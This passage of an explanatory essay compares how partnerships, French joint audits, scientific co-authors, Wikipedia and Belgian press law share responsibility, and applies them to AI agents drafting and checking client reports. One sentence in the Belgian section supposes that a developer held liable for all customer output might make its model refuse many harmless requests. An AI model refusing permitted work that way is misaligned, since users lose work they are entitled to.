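These calculations all assume that each report is either right or wrong, but somebody has to decide what counts as wrong. A checker can compare a figure with its source, but a report with accurate figures and a shallow analysis will pass unless the standard also covers the analysis. Adding checkers who apply the same standard won't reveal that it omits something the client needs. Even under Monperrus's proposal, developers would specify what the software has to do.

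Checks can also conflict even when each is correct by its own standard. A report might fail a privacy check because its appendix contains customers' details, then fail an accuracy check once they are removed because nobody can verify the totals. A vote won't settle this, because the checks test different things. Voting on each question separately can even pass a report that most reviewers would reject, as with the votes on data and method. Somebody has to decide whether privacy or verification matters more, or find a way to provide both, such as showing the details only to an auditor.

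Finally, somebody has to decide when to stop revising. A checker that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good reports will, over 20 independent rounds, object at least once to 64 per cent of them. An agent that keeps revising until no checker objects could therefore go on changing a report that was already fine, and might introduce new errors.

A firm can decide when to stop checking a report by comparing the cost of each further check with the amount it saves. If an error costs 100,000 euros, the first careful check saves an average of 8,000 euros per report, an independent second check saves 1,600 and a third saves 320. At 500 euros a check, the firm should stop after two. If the second checker's misses had the 0.56 correlation with the first's, the second check would save only about 700 euros, barely more than it costs. The firm can set this rule once for each type of report, without anyone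 approving individual reports, but a person still has to estimate what an error would cost the client and revise the rule if the estimate proves wrong.

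## How human organisations work without a final decision-maker

People shared responsibility for work long before AI agents existed, often without anyone having the final say. Business partners, pairs of auditors, scientific co-authors and Wikipedia's editors each share it differently. Belgian press law instead makes one party at a time responsible.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the work | Who answers to outsiders | Who bears the cost of an error | What record exists |
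|---|---|---|---|---|
| General partnership | A majority of the partners, if they hear about it in time | The firm and every partner | All partners, equally unless they agree otherwise | The firm's books |
| Joint audit in France | Either firm can refuse to share the other's opinion | Both firms | Each firm its own part, usually through insurance | Each firm's file, with its review of the other's work |
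| Scientific paper | Any author | Every author | The authors' reputations, unevenly | The paper, sometimes with a list of who did what |
| Wikipedia | Usually nobody beforehand, but almost anyone can undo it | Each editor, for their own edits | Readers, and the volunteers who clean up | Almost every version of every page |
| Belgian newspaper | The publisher | The author, or the next party in line | Usually the author alone | The name on the article |

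### Why partners stopped guaranteeing one another

In an ordinary English partnership, any partner can commit the whole firm. Suppose three consultants run a firm and one carelessly sends a client a wrong figure, which costs the client 100,000 euros. Under the Partnership Act 1890, the client can collect all of it from either of the other two, even one who knew nothing about the figure. Unless they have agreed otherwise, the partners share the firm's loss equally.

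The Act also gives partners ways to protect themselves. Nobody can join without the consent of every partner, each partner can inspect the books at any time, and a majority can settle ordinary disagreements. A partner in a firm with no fixed term can leave by giving notice, but remains liable for the firm's earlier debts. These protections work well enough for three people who share an office, but in a firm of 600, each partner would have to watch 599 colleagues, most of them in cities they rarely visit.

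The risk of sharing liability with one's partners became obvious around 1990. When the American accounting firm Laventhol & Horwath went bankrupt, its partners had to pay some of its debts with their own money. Regulators were also suing lawyers and accountants who had advised failed savings banks. In 1991 Texas created the *limited liability partnership*, in which partners no longer had to pay for one another's malpractice. Other states followed, and Parliament created a British version in 2000. Many large accounting and law firms adopted the new form.

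The original Texas law kept partners liable for their own carelessness, for work they supervised and for errors they knew about. That seems sensible, because a partner can do something about those errors. However, if a firm's negligence costs more than its assets and insurance can cover, the clients now bear the rest, although they have never been able to monitor the partners' work. Before the reform, the partners carried that risk, but they could no longer monitor one another either.

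### Two auditors and one opinion

Large French companies have to hire two audit firms. France introduced the rule for listed companies in 1966 and later extended it to all companies that publish consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company's figures with those of its subsidiaries. H2A, the French audit regulator, confirmed in its *Rapport de suivi du marché 2025* (2025) that the rule still applied.

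*Joint Audit in France* (2022), published by H2A's predecessor, H3C, describes the procedure for joint audits. The two firms plan the audit together, divide the work, review each other's files and then give a joint opinion on the accounts. Neither can overrule the other, and if they can't agree, their report sets out both opinions. Investors therefore learn about the disagreement without anyone having to settle it. A consulting firm could also tell its client when two AI agents checking a figure disagree, which would be more useful than picking one answer by rule and not mentioning the disagreement.

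French law assumes that two auditors who sign the same opinion share it. If both were at fault and an investor lost money as a result, they would be jointly and severally liable, though H3C's English text calls this "several liability". Professional insurance covers the risk of having to pay the other firm's share. Disciplinary penalties are individual. An auditor who openly disagrees in the report is not assumed to share the opinion, so an auditor with doubts has a good reason to express them.

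A joint audit fails if one firm does the work and the other only signs. H3C presumes that the work is balanced if neither firm has more than 60 per cent of the hours and fees, and unbalanced if one has more than 70 per cent. Denmark required joint audits for listed companies from 1930 but never set a minimum share. In over half of the Danish audits in a survey that H3C cites, one firm received more than 80 per cent of the fees. H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* describes the "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. Such auditors were apparently uncommon, but the name remained in use. After a financial scandal, the Danish parliament voted in 2001 to end the requirement, and 98 per cent of listed companies had a single auditor by 2019.

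Joint audits probably cost more than single audits. H3C cites estimates of 10 to 30 per cent more. The International Federation of Accountants' *Joint Audit The Bottom Line* reports that large French companies, except the very largest, paid 10 to 28 per cent more than British ones with single auditors.

It is less clear whether the extra money buys better audits. Researchers often judge audit quality by *accruals*, the income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands. Unusually large accruals can indicate that managers have manipulated the profit. *Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied Danish companies from 2002 to 2010 and found that joint audits were associated with higher fees, but not with significantly fewer abnormal accruals. *Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026) instead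 measured how readily auditors warn that a company may not survive, and found that France's higher fees were associated with better audits and a lower risk of audit failure.

The two results may differ because they were measured differently, or because France enforced the sharing of work and Denmark didn't. France also differs from its neighbours in many ways besides its auditing rules. H3C says a second auditor helped uncover problems at two French companies, Vivendi Universal and Marionnaud. Those cases are encouraging, but H3C chose them to defend a system it regulated.

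H3C's preference for an even split of the work has little support. *Joint Audits* (2018) found that French audits with more balanced work had higher fees and lower quality. *Joint audit work allocation in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) found no significant link between balance and quality in France. Two firms that each do half the work may lose time coordinating, or each may rely too much on the other. But French rules discourage the most lopsided splits, so these studies provide little evidence on whether a joint auditor who does very little of the work is useful.

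A weak second auditor might even do harm. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* presents an economic model suggesting that audit quality could fall if large companies had to hire at least one firm from outside the four biggest. A client choosing a second supplier to check AI-written work should therefore care more about how good that supplier is than about whether it does exactly half the work.

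### Every author answers for the paper

Scientists share responsibility for a paper by putting their names on it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets the best-known rules. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires each author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped write or critically review the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it.

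The last condition requires each author to make sure that somebody properly investigates any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity. A statistician on a paper about surgery doesn't have to know how to operate, but if a reader doubts the surgical records, the statistician can't simply reply that those were somebody else's job. Authors should also be able to say which colleague is responsible for which part. This seems a good model for companies that share AI-assisted work, since each would have to help investigate a problem even if another company had caused it.

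Every author must approve the final version of a research paper, so any of them can block it. Journals refer disputes about who counts as an author to the institution where the research took place, rather than settling them. Unanimous approval can mean a lot with four authors, but a 2015 physics paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154, and most of them can't have checked more than a small part of it.

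Some journals ask for a *guarantor*. The BMJ, a British medical journal, expects this person to accept full responsibility for the work, to have had access to the data and to have controlled the decision to publish. That much control makes the guarantor close to a final arbiter. Readers know whom to ask about the work, but the guarantor may be no better than the other authors at judging parts of it outside the guarantor's own field. A journal can ask for a guarantor and still hold the other authors accountable.

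ICMJE doesn't allow AI systems to be authors, because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. People remain responsible for everything they submit, and must disclose how they used AI. This rule would prevent an author from naming a chatbot as responsible for an invented reference.

Co-authors rarely have to pay money for a bad paper, but its retraction can damage their reputations. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who didn't. Citations of their earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10 per cent. When the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones, but the study found no such difference for honest mistakes.

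Within a team, eminence seems to protect scientists when a paper is retracted. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), the economist Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues found that retractions barely reduced citations of eminent co-authors' earlier work. Less eminent co-authors lost many citations, especially if they had worked with somebody eminent. Readers who don't know who made a mistake may assume it was the person they hadn't heard of, whereas a fraud investigation may show what a famous scientist did. A record of who did what could make the penalty fairer.

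Admitting a mistake also appears to help. *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by some of the same researchers, found that authors who reported an error themselves didn't lose citations to their earlier papers. Scientists who discover a mistake therefore have a reason to admit it, whereas a company that would immediately owe 100,000 euros may not.

### Wikipedia publishes first and corrects later

Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief. On most pages a change appears as soon as somebody makes it, and others can alter or undo it just as quickly. Editors who disagree are supposed to discuss the change until they reach a consensus, which depends on the strength of the arguments as well as the number of people on each side. Administrators can lock a page or block an editor, and an elected committee rules on serious disputes about behaviour, but neither has the final say on what an article should contain.

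Wikipedia's page history shows which account made each change and when. This lets editors restore an earlier version in seconds, so nobody has to approve every change first. But restoring a page doesn't undo harm already done. In 2005 someone added a false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler might have been involved in the Kennedy assassinations, and it stayed on the site for about four months.

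Readers who rely on a mistake in Wikipedia generally have nobody to claim compensation from. Editors are legally responsible for what they write, but many use pseudonyms. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, doesn't guarantee that articles are correct, and American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. This lack of recourse is easier to accept for a free encyclopedia than for a report that a client has paid for.

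AI-written text strains this system because it takes so little time to write. If an agent can produce an article in a minute and a volunteer needs 20 minutes to check the sources, one person running an agent continuously could keep 20 volunteers busy. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said that colleagues "were being overwhelmed" by reports of problems related to language models.

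Wikipedia's English-language edition responded by tightening its rules. Its November 2025 guideline was only that people shouldn't use language models to write new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a broader ban on using the models to generate or rewrite articles. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. Editors can still ask a model to improve their own writing if they review its suggestions and it adds no content of its own. The rules also allow some use in translation.

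Wikipedia's editors needed several attempts to agree on a rule for AI-generated content. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), earlier proposals failed because editors found each version too vague or too rigid, although they agreed that they needed a rule. A final arbiter could have picked a version and revised it later. Consensus was slower, but volunteers may be more willing to enforce a rule they helped to write.

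### Belgium makes one party responsible at a time

Belgian press law deliberately avoids making everyone involved in an article responsible for it. Article 25, in the English text of FRA's *The Belgian Constitution*, protects the publisher, printer and distributor from prosecution if the author is known and lives in Belgium. Otherwise, responsibility passes to the publisher, then the printer and finally the distributor.

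The rule dates from 1831, soon after Belgium became independent from the Netherlands. Nounckele (2008) explains in *La responsabilité en cascade des journalistes (art. 25 de la Constitution)* that the earlier Dutch law had made authors, publishers, printers and distributors liable together. Belgium's founders feared that a printer who could be held liable for an article would refuse to print it. One of them, Charles de Brouckère, called censorship by printers a hundred times more harmful to liberty than censorship by the government.

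The Belgians rejected joint liability because it would make people check one another's work, although that is usually an argument for it. A printer can't easily tell whether an accusation is true, and refusing anything controversial is easier than investigating it. An AI developer held responsible for everything its customers published might likewise make its model refuse many harmless requests.

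Belgium's highest ordinary court confirmed in 1996 that the rule covers claims for compensation as well as criminal cases. Publishers can still be liable for their own faults, such as promoting a damaging article sensationally. They also lose their immunity if they help write or change the article, and can then be liable, together with the author, for the whole loss. This protects writers from interference, but it also gives a publisher who suspects a mistake a reason to leave the text alone.

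The person harmed by the article may have trouble collecting damages, because responsibility passes to the publisher if the author is unknown or lives abroad, but not if the author is poor. Belgian law normally protects employees from paying for occasional minor mistakes at work. In 2006 the constitutional court held that this protection doesn't extend to employed journalists, because it would undermine the order of responsibility in Article 25. Nounckele describes journalists who have to buy expensive insurance, and critics who would rather make the publisher responsible first. France already does this in criminal cases.

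The publisher-first order would suit AI-assisted work better. A client knows which firm sent the report, and that firm usually has more money than the employee who ran the agent. Starting with the author would immediately cause a dispute about whether the author was the employee, the drafting company or nobody. If a newspaper let an agent write and publish an article by itself, a Belgian court might find that there was no author and hold the publisher responsible. However, according to *Belgium Media Law Guide* (Debusseré, 2026), lawyers still disagree about whether the rule covers digital publications.

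### Why an aircraft has a captain

Aviation rules give one pilot final authority. The American rule, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and gives that pilot final authority over its operation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) also gives the pilot in command final authority. Under the British rule, CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, the pilot in command is responsible even when someone else is at the controls.

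*Who's the boss*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that a pilot can depart from the regulations in an emergency that requires immediate action. It compares this authority to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail.

An emergency in the air may leave only seconds to decide, and the crew can't go back and try the other option. If one pilot wants to land and the other wants to climb away, either plan might be safe, but doing half of each could be fatal. The crew therefore has to know in advance whose decision counts. The British military's *RA 2115* similarly warns that misunderstanding an aircraft commander's responsibility could increase the risk to life.

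Even when a crew has a captain, other people still need to check the captain's decisions. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began to take off while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the other plane had left the runway, but the captain was sure it had and carried on. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines have since trained crews to challenge a captain who may be making a mistake, and captains to listen.

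An airline captain has the final say on a flight but doesn't normally pay for damage; passengers claim from the airline. A firm could separate decision-making from liability in the same way for AI-assisted work that can't wait or be undone, such as shutting down a faulty heating system that an agent controls. Most reports can wait an hour while people discuss a doubtful figure, so they have less need for a single decision-maker.

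### Can AI agents be part of such a group?

Responsibility is easier to share when people choose one another, can inspect the work, can leave, have something to lose and can undo their mistakes. None of the five arrangements fully meets all these conditions. French auditors don't choose each other, because the company appoints both. According to testimony at the Assemblée nationale, they serve for at least six years and can't resign partway through. Wikipedia's editors usually have no money at stake. Large partnerships could still control who joined, but their partners could no longer follow one another's work, and many gave up unlimited liability. The ability to inspect the work therefore seems more important than the ability to choose colleagues or leave, though five arrangements are too few to be sure.

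Agents can pick other agents for a task, but they lose nothing if they pick badly. The companies behind them can choose instead, much as members of a lending group try to keep out unreliable neighbours. The consulting firm can select both suppliers, and the checking company can ask for a say in whose drafts it checks. But a supplier may replace the model inside its agent without telling anyone. For the other companies, this is rather like a new partner joining without their consent. Their contracts should require notice of such changes and time to test the new version.

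A checking agent can inspect a report more thoroughly than many people would, because it has time to read the whole draft and every source, whereas a lunch auditor read a summary. It may still miss errors that a similar model made, and it can't learn from the report alone how well the drafting company tested its agent. To find that out, the checking company's staff have to ask, which the lawyers in Lacey's case failed to do, and the drafting company has to share its test results and logs, as French auditors share their files. If the drafting company keeps everything secret, the checking company would be wise not to guarantee the whole report.

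An agent can refuse a task, but it has no future liability to escape by leaving a project. A way to withhold its endorsement of the work may be enough. French auditors can't resign but can publish their disagreement, and a scientist can refuse to approve a paper. A veto would give the checking agent a similar power. The agent's supplier can end its contract with the firm, but this is a poor way to stop one bad report, because the supplier may not hear about the report until the client has complained.

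Agents have no money or career to lose, so their suppliers and deployers have to stand in for them. How well they can do this depends on their assets, their insurance and the limits in their contracts. Concern for their reputation may not be enough. A partner in a three-person firm may depend on a single client, while a drafting company that earns 3,000 euros from the consulting firm might hardly notice losing its business. Other customers will avoid the drafting company only if they learn that its agent was at fault. Otherwise, they may blame whichever company they know least about, as can happen to co-authors after a retraction. Suppliers that agree to share responsibility should therefore let the firm tell clients who they are.

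Whether people can undo a mistake depends more on the work than on who did it. An agent can restore an old version of a document as easily as a Wikipedia editor can, and coding agents already fix many of their own errors. But an agent can send the same wrong figure to a thousand clients before anybody notices, and correcting the report won't reverse what the clients did with it. A deployer can limit the damage by keeping old versions, sending new kinds of report to a few clients first, and delaying payments long enough for someone to cancel them. If none of this is possible, the deployer should name a person who can stop the agent, and give them enough time and information to do it.
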